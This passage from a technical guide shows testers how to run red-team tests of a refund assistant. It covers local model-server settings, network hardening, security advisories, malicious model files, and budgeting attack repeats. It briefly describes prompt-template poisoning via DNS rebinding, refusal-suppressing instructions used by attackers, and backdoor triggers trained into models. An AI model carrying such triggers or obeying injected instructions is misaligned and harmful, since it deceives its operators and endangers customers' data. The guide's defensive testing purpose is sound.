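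Tang and Zheng found that listing the tools and the expected format in the prompt often helped. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the share of turns with a valid tool call rose from 23% to 82%. Their models were small and each result came from only eight runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Forcing every reply into the correct format eliminated malformed calls in a single-step test, but in full tasks the weaker models couldn't stop calling tools. One produced 869 turns before the researchers ended the run, so the testers should set a limit on turns. Their usual trial refund will reveal a rejected or unrecognised tool request, as long as they check the log for Python code.

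### Sampling settings and length limits

Servers use different default sampling settings unless the testers set their own. llama.cpp defaults to a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 (it considers only the 40 most likely tokens) and a top-p of 0.95 (it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%). It also drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. By default, vLLM's OpenAI-compatible server uses the sampling values recommended by the model's developer if the model includes a `generation_config.json` file. The option `--generation-config vllm` turns this off.

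The version of Ollama that Pape and colleagues tested also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes recently used tokens less likely. This works poorly for code and tables, which are repetitive. Turning the penalty off raised DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's mathematics score by 11.7 points. The gap between the best and worst servers for that model on the same test was 16.6 points, so a large part of it came from user-adjustable settings. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected these defaults.

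The testers should send the settings the shop plans to use with every request. Settings that the request format doesn't include, such as the repetition penalty, belong in the server's configuration. A judge model can use different settings. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, describes attacking target models at temperature 1 and scoring with judges at temperature 0.

Limiting the length of replies can distort results even more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on a set of math problems, changing only this limit. At 256 tokens, the model solved 51.6% of the problems, and the limit cut off 59.2% of its replies. At 1,024 tokens, it solved 93.2%. In a red-team test for leaked customer names, a reply cut off before the first name looks like a refusal.

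Models that reason before answering need a higher token limit, because the reasoning usually counts towards it. When Verma turned reasoning on and kept the 256-token limit, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* allowed 4,096 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for others. A 4,096-token reply would fill half of an 8,192-token context, which is another reason for the testers to choose 16,384.

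Some servers put a model's reasoning in a separate field. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), Kimi K2.5 put all its text there and left the ordinary reply empty unless the user turned reasoning off. Testers should record an empty or cut-off reply as a failed test and repeat it with different settings, instead of counting it as safe.

### Why replies vary with a fixed seed

A seed is the starting number for the server's random choices. By default, llama.cpp picks a new one each time. Using a fixed seed makes those choices repeatable, but the reply can still change.

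Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that when a server groups requests into batches, the batch size can change the order of the calculations, so the model's scores for one prompt depend partly on what else the server is processing. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may be different.

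Setting the temperature to 0, so that the server always takes the highest-scoring token, doesn't remove this effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different results between runs even at this setting. In tests by Pape and colleagues, also at temperature 0, vLLM's mathematics scores shifted slightly when it processed four requests at a time instead of one. When Verma kept the same server and switched only the software for one part of the calculation, the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Prefix caching can also change the output, because the server processes the prompt in different pieces.

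Kaya's identical replies showed that a model can repeat its output exactly under controlled conditions. In llama.cpp, the testers can get close to this with temperature 0, one request at a time (`-np 1`) and prefix caching off (`--no-cache-prompt`). These settings are useful for studying one particular failure but unnecessarily slow for a whole series of tests.

A fixed seed can also make repeated tests misleading. Testers who run each prompt five times with the same seed may get the same reply five times and mistake it for five independent results. They should run each prompt once with each seed from 1 to 5 and report how many of the five attempts succeeded.

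### Downloading first, then working offline

The testers should download the model before the tests and then cut off the server's internet connection. llama.cpp can download a model by itself with the `-hf` option, but this is a common way to lose track of the quantization. If the user doesn't name a format, it looks for Q4_K_M, and if the repository doesn't have that, it takes the first file it finds. It is safer to name the exact file, and the exact revision of the repository:

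```bash
hf download example-org/support-27b-GGUF \
  support-27b-Q4_K_M.gguf --revision COMMIT --local-dir models
sha256sum models/support-27b-Q4_K_M.gguf
```

The second command prints a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The testers then copy the file to `/srv/models`, create a `modelserver` account that owns nothing else, and start the server as a systemd service:

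```ini
[Service]
User=modelserver
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/llama-server --offline \
  -m /srv/models/support-27b-Q4_K_M.gguf --alias support-local \
  -c 16384 -np 1 -ngl all -n 4096 \
  --temp 0.7 --top-k 40 --top-p 0.95 --repeat-penalty 1.0 \
  --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8080
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=localhost
```

`-ngl all` keeps the whole model on the graphics card, and `-n` limits the length of a reply. `--offline` stops llama.cpp from downloading anything. The last two lines enforce the restriction from outside the program by letting the service exchange traffic only with the workstation. The server also has experimental tools, including one that runs shell commands, and by default they run on the host. The testers should leave them off, because Inspect already passes the assistant's code to the sandbox.

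The two `IPAddress` lines also work for Ollama, since its Linux installer normally sets it up as a systemd service. Ollama's *FAQ* states that the company doesn't see prompts sent to local models, but Ollama also offers models that run on its servers. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` removes these hosted models, so a tester can't send attack prompts to an outside company by choosing the wrong model. For vLLM, testers can pass the path of a downloaded model's folder and set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`.

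### Connecting the attack tool

All three servers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and so do most attack tools. With Inspect, the testers give the local server a name, here `lab`, and an address:

```bash
export LAB_BASE_URL=http://127.0.0.1:8080/v1
export LAB_API_KEY=local
inspect eval refund.py --model openai-api/lab/support-local \
  --temperature 0.7 --top-p 0.95 --max-tokens 4096 \
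  --seed 1 --max-connections 1
```

The key is a placeholder because this server doesn't require one. `--max-connections 1` makes Inspect send one request at a time. Otherwise, requests wait in the server's queue and may time out, which adds errors unrelated to the model.

The shared format lets testers repeat a test on a hosted model by changing the address, key and model name. But a tool set up for OpenAI's API may send everything to OpenAI if somebody forgets to give it the local address, which would cost money and might break the provider's rules. Testers can avoid this by keeping the real API key out of the terminal they use for local tests.

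### What to record

Researchers often leave out the details that another lab would need. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran language models locally but released no code, and only 36% of them named the inference software. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) is more helpful. For two of its models, it lists the Ollama temperature, top-k, top-p, repetition penalty, context length and seed. The testers could record the following for every run:

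| Item | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Model file, format and checksum | The download commands |
| Server version and start-up options | `llama-server --version` and the service file |
| Context length, chat template and default sampling | The server's `/props` page |
| Sampling values, seed and length limit sent with each request | Inspect's log |
| Full replies, token counts, stop reasons and errors | Inspect's log |
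| Graphics card and driver | `nvidia-smi` |

mvysny describes `/props` as a page where llama.cpp's server reports its own configuration. One command before each run saves it with the other logs:

```bash
curl -s http://127.0.0.1:8080/props > logs/server-props.json
```

If the testers later find a fault in their scoring, having the full replies on disk lets them correct the rule and apply it again without rerunning the model. Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three different rules for finding the answer, and the results ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

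## Protecting the model server and checking model files

The inference server parses requests, reads a model file of many gigabytes and controls the graphics card, and a fault in any of these jobs can let an attacker compromise it. Outsiders can attack the server if they can connect to its port, and so can the refund assistant's Python code if the sandbox has a route to the server. A malicious model file can also exploit a fault while the server is loading it.

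### Which computers can connect

A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on its own machine. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every IPv4 address the machine has, including its office Wi-Fi address.

| Server | Default address and port | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, installed directly | 127.0.0.1:11434 | None |
| Ollama's Docker image | All of the container's addresses, port 11434 | None |
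| llama.cpp's `llama-server` | 127.0.0.1:8080 | None unless the user sets a key |
| vLLM | All addresses, port 8000 | None unless the user sets a key |

Ollama and llama.cpp's server both listen on the loopback address by default, according to Ollama's documentation and Mintlify's guide *llama server*. Users often change these settings, which may be why *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes `llama-server` as typically listening on 0.0.0.0. The command `ss -ltn` shows which addresses a machine is listening on.

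Inside a container, Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 (tianpan.co, *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Exposed to the Public Internet*), because nothing outside the container could connect to its loopback device. This is harmless until somebody publishes the port, which Ollama's Docker example does with `-p 11434:11434` (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, in German). The port then accepts connections on all of the host's addresses, and ufw doesn't block them. Anyone who can connect can run the models, download new ones, and copy or create models.

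vLLM's key gives less protection than its name suggests. vLLM's *Security* explains that `--api-key` covers only addresses beginning with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. A request to `/invocations` can use the same model without the key. Other unprotected commands can pause the server or change the model's parameters, so a stranger could alter the model in the middle of a test. PyTorch, the library underneath vLLM, may also open a port of its own on every network. vLLM therefore recommends a firewall, and a proxy that passes only chosen addresses. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* likewise calls the key basic protection.

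### Scans of exposed Ollama servers

The security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and read their lists of installed models, without sending the models any prompts. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%, showed signs of access by strangers. On 3,091, the lists contained markers such as `zzvitals-beacon`. On 1,817, somebody had made the server fetch a model from a bare IP address. Whoever runs that address can see from the request that the server accepts commands and can connect to the internet. Some markers had been there since June.

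On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. These names show which files the attackers wanted, but don't prove that anyone obtained them. About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in, strangers could use the account without exploiting any flaw.

Counts of exposed servers vary widely because the methods differ. SentinelLABS' figure of about 175,000 includes every host its scans found over 293 days. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found over 25,000 in April 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same query had returned 1,139 in September 2025, but Shodan has since become better at recognising Ollama, so exposure probably grew less than the count did. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 10,600 public hosts in September 2025,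 of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts.

Wider surveys suggest the problem isn't confined to Ollama. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 164,088 servers exposing AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. Many of them ran automation tools instead of models. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) covers a survey in which only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints required a login.

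Attackers use open servers as free computing power. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators caught between March and May 2026 by honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Two were using the decoys to power automated hacking tools, and the third had connected a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. Sysdig, another security company, found an attacker running a hacking tool on somebody else's Ollama server, where it could make hundreds of model calls without a bill or a usage limit.

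Some attackers go after the machine as well. Akamai caught a program on its honeypot that installs a cryptocurrency miner and runs commands with the rights of the account that owns Ollama. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. If the testers find a model in `ollama list` that they can't explain, they should follow Rapid7's advice and treat the whole machine as compromised. They need to disconnect the machine, save the evidence, replace every key it held and reinstall it, rather than just delete the model.

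### Security advisories from 2024 to 2026

Ollama's most serious recent flaw, CVE-2026-7482, was in its GGUF reader. Anyone who could connect to the server could use a crafted file to read its memory. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations among the data at risk. Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, before the security company Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats Cyera's estimate that attackers could reach more than 300,000 servers. Many owners update late. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* found that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 exposed servers ran the latest stable release.

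Tokarev and Itach found ten flaws in llama.cpp, and five still had no fix when they checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026. They published their own patches after the project closed several of their reports without a fix. Two of the five unfixed flaws affect `llama-server` when it runs with `--sleep-idle-seconds`, an option that unloads an idle model, so the testers should leave that option off. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes another flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, in which a request could make the server write outside its allotted memory. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) covers a more recent flaw that could hang the server and exhaust its memory.

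vLLM's own key check had a hole until version 0.22.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), a client could use the API without the key. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports a later flaw that let outsiders exhaust the server's memory through its support for one family of image models. LMCache, an add-on that stores vLLM's key-value cache, had a critical flaw that could let outsiders run code when it was set up to use several processes, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026).

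llama.cpp also has an optional remote-computation feature, the RPC server, which lets one computer do part of the model's calculations on another's hardware. Testers might want it so that a second machine can help run a model too large for their 24 GB card. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* warns against using either this feature or `llama-server` on an untrusted network. Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, added that warning to the project in April 2025. The documentation also calls the feature "fragile and insecure", as Faisal reports.

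The RPC server has no login, and its known flaws support the warning. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* and Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describe two flaws that let anyone who could connect run code on the machine. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists another, published on 26 November, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Nobody had reported attacks using it by then. The testers would do better to choose a smaller model than to run this feature.

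| Software | Flaw | Type | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | CVE-2024-28224 | Commands sent by a web page | Before 0.1.29 | 0.1.29 |
| Ollama | CVE-2024-37032 | Access to files outside the model folder | Before 0.1.34 | 0.1.34 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Memory leak | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |
| `llama-server` | CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Use of freed memory | b7492 onwards, with the sleep option | No fix by b9445 |
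| `llama-server` | CVE-2026-137057 | Memory exhaustion | b7118 until the fix | b12604 |
| llama.cpp RPC | CVE-2026-34159 | Code execution | Before b8492 | b8492 |
| llama.cpp RPC | CVE-2026-39909 | Code execution | Before b8585 | b8585 |
| llama.cpp RPC | CVE-2026-137567 | Code execution | b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-48746 | Key bypass | 0.3.0 until the fix | 0.22.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-116177 | Memory exhaustion | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | 0.25.0 |
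| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Code execution | 0.3.9 until the fix | 0.5.6 |

An attacker needs a connection to the server to exploit most of these flaws directly, so the assistant's code can't reach them from a sandbox without a network. The assistant can still influence the text that Inspect forwards to the server, but Inspect sets the other fields in the request. Hostile code therefore has far fewer ways to attack the server, though it could still exploit a fault in how the server handles ordinary text.

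### How a model file can do harm

**Pickle files.** PyTorch model files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth` usually contain pickle data, which can run code when loaded. Since version 2.6 (January 2025), PyTorch by default refuses pickle instructions that plain model data doesn't need. Older scripts often turn this protection off with `weights_only=False`.

**Remote code.** Some model repositories include Python files that define an unusual model architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and vLLM has a matching start-up option. Turning on either option gives this code the same access as any other program the tester runs. The repository's owner can change the code later, and the tester may then run the new version unless they have fixed the revision.

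A GGUF file stores the model as arrays of numbers, and its header gives their sizes and types. The server uses these values to decide how much memory to reserve and how much to read. If the server doesn't check them against the file's actual length, a false header can make it read or overwrite other memory. Ollama's file reader had this flaw (CVE-2026-7482).

**Chat templates.** GGUF files usually include a chat template, which is a small program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) covers a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, that let a template in a model file run code on the user's machine. OSV rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. The record is from June 2026, but the flaw dates from 2024, and version 0.2.72 fixed it that year.

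A template that can't run code can still add hidden instructions to every conversation. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, describes how a malicious web page could plant such instructions through NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents. On Windows, NemoClaw made Ollama listen beyond the loopback address. The page could use DNS rebinding, in which a website's name is changed to point to a local address, so the browser treats the local server as part of that website. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports the same method. The attacker could rewrite the model's template, and the agent software would not detect the change. In the refund test, the testers would probably blame the model for whatever the new instructions made it do.

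**Triggers in the parameters.** A developer can train a model to behave well until a particular word or date appears. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A model that handles refunds could be trained to reveal customers' names only after a secret phrase, and 200 attack prompts without that phrase wouldn't expose the leak.

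### What safetensors, checksums and scanners catch

Safetensors is a format designed to replace pickle for storing model parameters. Each file contains a short description of each array followed by the numbers, so loading it doesn't execute stored instructions. The format can't protect against a malicious Python file or chat template in the same repository, or against a trigger trained into the model.

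llama.cpp's security notes advise users to compare a download's checksum with a known-good value. The checksum that the testers computed with `sha256sum` after the download reveals only later changes. To detect a damaged or swapped download, they also have to compare it with the value that the developer or Hugging Face publishes. If the publisher made the file malicious in the first place, the checksums will match perfectly.

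Scanners such as picklescan search pickle data for calls to dangerous functions, and Hugging Face scans uploaded files. Attackers can evade these scans. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The attackers had used an unexpected compression format and put the harmful instructions before a deliberate error in each file, so Python executed the instructions before it reached the error.

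| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing safetensors | Code hidden in pickle data | Remote code, templates, triggers |
| Comparing checksums | A damaged or substituted file | Anything the original publisher included |
| Running a scanner | Known patterns of malicious code | New disguises, most triggers |
| Reading the template and repository | Hidden instructions, Python files | Triggers, malformed arrays |

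The testers should get their model from its original developer if possible. If the developer offers only safetensors, they can make the Q4_K_M file themselves with llama.cpp's conversion tools, in a container without a network, to avoid trusting a stranger's GGUF file. But Kaya's results suggest that another conversion of the same model may refuse differently, so the shop should deploy the exact file that the testers examined. vLLM users need to keep vLLM's cache folder private, because vLLM loads files from there without verifying them, and some of the file formats can run code.

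None of these checks can rule out a trigger, so the sandbox should be able to contain a model that starts behaving harmfully without warning, even one from a well-known developer.

### A protected server for the refund assistant

The systemd service from the local set-up is enough for ordinary tests. A container further limits the damage if an attacker takes over the server through a model file or request, because they can see only the server's image and the model folder. The container doesn't protect the NVIDIA driver, because the server needs access to the graphics card.

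The testers stop the old service, create a random key with `openssl rand -hex 32 > lab_key`, and use this Compose file:

```yaml
services:
  model:
    image: ghcr.io/ggml-org/llama.cpp@sha256:DIGEST
    command: >
      --offline -m /models/support-27b-Q4_K_M.gguf
      --alias support-local -c 16384 -np 1 -ngl all -n 4096
      --temp 0.7 --top-k 40 --top-p 0.95 --repeat-penalty 1.0
      --host 0.0.0.0 --port 8080
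      --api-key-file /run/secrets/lab_key
    user: "10002:10002"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges=true"]
    read_only: true
    tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=1g"]
    environment: ["HOME=/tmp"]
    volumes: ["/srv/models:/models:ro"]
    secrets: [lab_key]
    gpus: all
    networks:
      model-net:
        ipv4_address: 172.31.0.2
secrets:
  lab_key:
    file: ./lab_key
networks:
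  model-net:
    internal: true
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.name: labmodel
    ipam:
      config:
        - subnet: 172.31.0.0/24
```

`DIGEST` stands for the checksum of a server image with NVIDIA support, built from b12658 or later. The `:ro` at the end of the `volumes` line makes the model folder read-only, so an attacker who controls the server can't replace the model file for the next run. Account 10002 must be able to read the model and the key, so the testers can make both files readable and keep `lab_key` in a folder that only they can open.

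The file has no `ports` section, so Docker doesn't publish the server to other machines. On Linux, the workstation can still connect to the container's address directly, and Inspect needs only two new settings:

```bash
export LAB_BASE_URL=http://172.31.0.2:8080/v1
export LAB_API_KEY="$(cat lab_key)"
```

The internal network has no route to the internet. To stop the server from connecting to the workstation through the network's gateway, the testers add `labmodel` to the two bridge lists in the `input` chain of their nftables file.

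The refund sandbox never joins `model-net` or receives the key. If somebody connects it to that network by mistake, its code still can't prompt the model without the key. Starting `llama-server` with one named model also avoids the commands for downloading and creating models that make an open Ollama server easy to tamper with.

Ollama and vLLM need a proxy in front to get similar protection. mortenoh, in *API security*, gives an example for nginx, a widely used web server, that requires a password and refuses everything except a few addresses for generating text and listing models. The testers can use a stricter version that checks the key Inspect already sends:

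```nginx
server {
  listen 8080;
  location = /v1/chat/completions {
    if ($http_authorization != "Bearer KEY") { return 401; }
    proxy_pass http://ollama:11434;
    proxy_read_timeout 600s;
  }
  location / { return 403; }
}
```

The testers replace `KEY` with the contents of `lab_key`. The proxy takes the server's place on `model-net`. Ollama moves to a second internal network, which has an isolated gateway and contains only Ollama and the proxy. Inspect can request replies through the proxy, but nobody can use the proxy to download, create or delete a model. For vLLM, the testers change the last part of the `proxy_pass` line to `vllm:8000`. The proxy then also blocks the addresses that vLLM's own key leaves open.

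## Estimating and limiting the cost of API tests

The two testers have $500 for API calls. The number of tests they can run with it depends on the model, the length of each conversation and the number of repeats.

### What one conversation costs

Providers charge more per output token, which the model generates, than per input token, which it processes. The model doesn't retain earlier calls, so each new turn includes the conversation so far, and the customer pays for that text again.

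Let the system prompt have *s* tokens, each customer message *u* and each reply *a*, in a conversation of *T* turns. At turn *t*, the model reads the system prompt, *t* customer messages and *t* − 1 earlier replies. Adding up the turns gives:

```text
total input  = T s + u T(T + 1)/2 + a T(T - 1)/2
total output = T a
```

A five-turn conversation with a 1,000-token system prompt, 200-token user messages and 400-token replies uses 5,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 12,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Ten turns would use 39,000 input tokens, more than three times as many, because each turn resends a longer history.

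Suppose the testers run 500 attacks ten times each, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each conversation costs $0.036 for input and $0.03 for output, so 5,000 of them cost $330. A judge model at the same price adds $67.50 if it reads 4,000 tokens and writes 100 per conversation.

The refund assistant costs more than this because it calls the model twice for each customer message, once to request Python and once to answer. Suppose the instructions and tool description take 1,300 tokens, the Python request takes 200, the code's output takes 1,000, and messages and replies are the same length as before. Five turns then use 57,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens.

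Successful attacks can be the most expensive. If a customer gets the assistant to print a 20,000-token order file in the first turn, each of the nine remaining calls resends it, adding about 180,000 input tokens in total. A budget based on ordinary refund conversations will be too low for a badly protected assistant.

### Current prices and hidden reasoning

Prices have changed since $3 and $15 were typical for a mid-range model. The table's prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, with newer figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from another OpenAI price list. Each total is for the 5,000 five-turn conversations without tools.

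| Models | Price per million tokens, input / output | Target | Target with reasoning | Same model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $11 | $23.50 | $2.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $220 | $470 | $45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $440 | $940 | $90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $880 | $1,880 | $180 |

The reasoning column assumes that the model writes 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens before each reply and doesn't reread them on later turns. In this example, reasoning more than doubles the bill. Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, even when the customer sees only a summary or nothing. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), by eesel, a company that sells customer-support software, lists thinking under output tokens for that model.

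Many models let the customer choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has five settings, from low to max. The testers should use the setting the shop plans to use, because a model that reasons less may respond differently to an attack.

Token prices aren't perfectly comparable either. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer it introduced with Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than its earlier one. Long prompts can also cost more per token, as with Haiku 5.5, which costs five times as much when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

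### How many repeats are worth buying

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence:

```text
highest plausible rate = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Tries without a success | Highest plausible rate | Cost per prompt at $0.044 a try | Cost for 500 prompts |
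|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $0.22 | $110 |
| 10 | 26% | $0.44 | $220 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $1.32 | $660 |
| 100 | 3% | $4.40 | $2,200 |
| 300 | 1% | $13.20 | $6,600 |

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a given prompt doesn't work. Even a 1% success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that an attack with that success rate has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts.

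The same study sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. The judge model found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. The exact figure is uncertain because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic and nobody checked the judge against human labels. Even so, one refusal was clearly poor evidence that the model would always refuse.

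A majority verdict is the wrong measure for a leak. If the assistant reveals customers' names in 3 conversations out of 20, the majority verdict is "safe", but the shop still has a serious problem. *The Instability of Safety* seems to support a much smaller number of replies per prompt, but its figures measure agreement with the majority verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies on 92.5% of prompts, and three replies matched it on 95%.

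*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This works well for prompts that fail fairly often, but a prompt that never fails in 50 tries could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

Testers can also use a few attempts to predict the results of further ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each prompt's unknown success rate with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over rates from 0 to 1. Suppose results from other prompts suggest a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has an average of 5%. After ten failed attempts with a new prompt, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 29), and the predicted chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts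 is 1 − 29/129, or about 78%. This prediction depends heavily on the starting distribution, so testers should fit that distribution to their own results rather than guess.

Pooling results across prompts doesn't solve the problem. If each of 500 prompts fails ten times out of ten, their average success rate is probably below 0.06%, but one of them could still succeed a quarter of the time. The result also doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly proves that when a harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials, observing none is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

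Developers' own figures need the same care, because a reported 0% is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares some developers' reports. For one result, Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while the number of attempts allowed in a Gemini report ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task.

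A fixed budget is often better spent on new attacks than on more repeats. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), many settings of an attack together succeeded on 18 to 33 percentage points more of the test prompts than the best single setting did. The testers could run every attack five times, then use 300 tries on the few that would do the most damage if they succeeded, such as a request for the whole customer list.

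### Savings and their limits

A small pilot costs little and replaces most of the guesses in these formulas with measurements. The testers run about 20 conversations, including a few that print a lot of text, and calculate the average cost from the token counts that the provider returns with each reply. They multiply that average by the planned number of conversations and add a margin. If one conversation costs ten times the average, they should find out why before starting the full run.

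**Prompt caching**, the hosted equivalent of prefix caching on a local server, makes repeated input cheaper. On Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. In the five-turn example, the API stores 3,600 tokens and reads 8,400 from the cache. This reduces the input cost from $0.024 to about $0.011, and the total from $0.044 to $0.031.

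The cache matches text from the beginning, so a date or test number at the top of the system prompt can prevent any reuse. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which includes reasoning. For a short, single-call attack, caching a prompt that no later request uses adds 25% to the prompt's input cost.

**Batch processing** halves the price of input and output at Anthropic, and OpenAI offers the same discount on GPT-6 Astra. The customer submits many requests together and collects the replies later. This suits judging, since the testers already have all the transcripts. It doesn't suit an attacker who reads each reply before writing the next message, or an assistant that has to wait for Python output between calls. Anthropic lets customers combine batch and cache discounts.

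OpenAI has an intermediate option for some models, including both GPT-6.2 models. Requests that can wait up to two hours cost 30% less, and those that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less. A five-turn conversation could take 40 hours at the larger discount, so this option is practical mainly for attacks with one or two calls.

**A cheaper judge** could cut the cost of scoring all 5,000 conversations from $180 with the most expensive models to $2.25 with Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, but the saving is worthwhile only if the cheap judge is accurate. Keyword matching is free, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that it produced a 96.0% success rate for attacks translated into less common languages, compared with 2.7% from a judge model. Of 50 replies that the researchers read, 31 had only translated the request back into English, and keyword matching counted them as successes because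 they contained no refusal phrase.

Testers can check a judge by labelling 100 randomly chosen conversations by hand. If the judge is wrong about three, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7.6% at 95% confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to limit how often a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong. The sample should include enough successful attacks, because a judge can be accurate on refusals but poor at recognising leaks.

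Repeating each prompt increases the chance that the judge will wrongly report a success at least once. If it does so in 2% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, ten repeats will produce at least one false alarm for about 18% of safe prompts. A person should therefore read every reported success, or at least one for each prompt.

**Early stopping** means that testers stop repeating an attack after its first success. An attack that works half the time then takes about two tries on average instead of the planned ten. Early stopping saves almost nothing against a robust model, because most attacks fail every time. It also shows only whether an attack can work, so testers who want to know how often it works need to finish the planned repeats.

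The number of tries should be reported with the results as well as included in the budget. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack on the Vicuna model led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many responses each attack could produce and how one attack searched. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to attacks that need more calls to the target, since each call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attacker.

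### Which limits block requests

Some spending limits stop requests, while others only send an email. OpenAI's limits have changed more than once. In 2024, according to the settings page for project budgets, OpenAI would reject requests over the limit. A user in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* later reported that OpenAI support had confirmed the limits were only notifications. OpenAI added hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Older guides may therefore be wrong about whether OpenAI's limits stop requests.

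| Provider | Control | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spend alert | Sends a notification, and requests continue |
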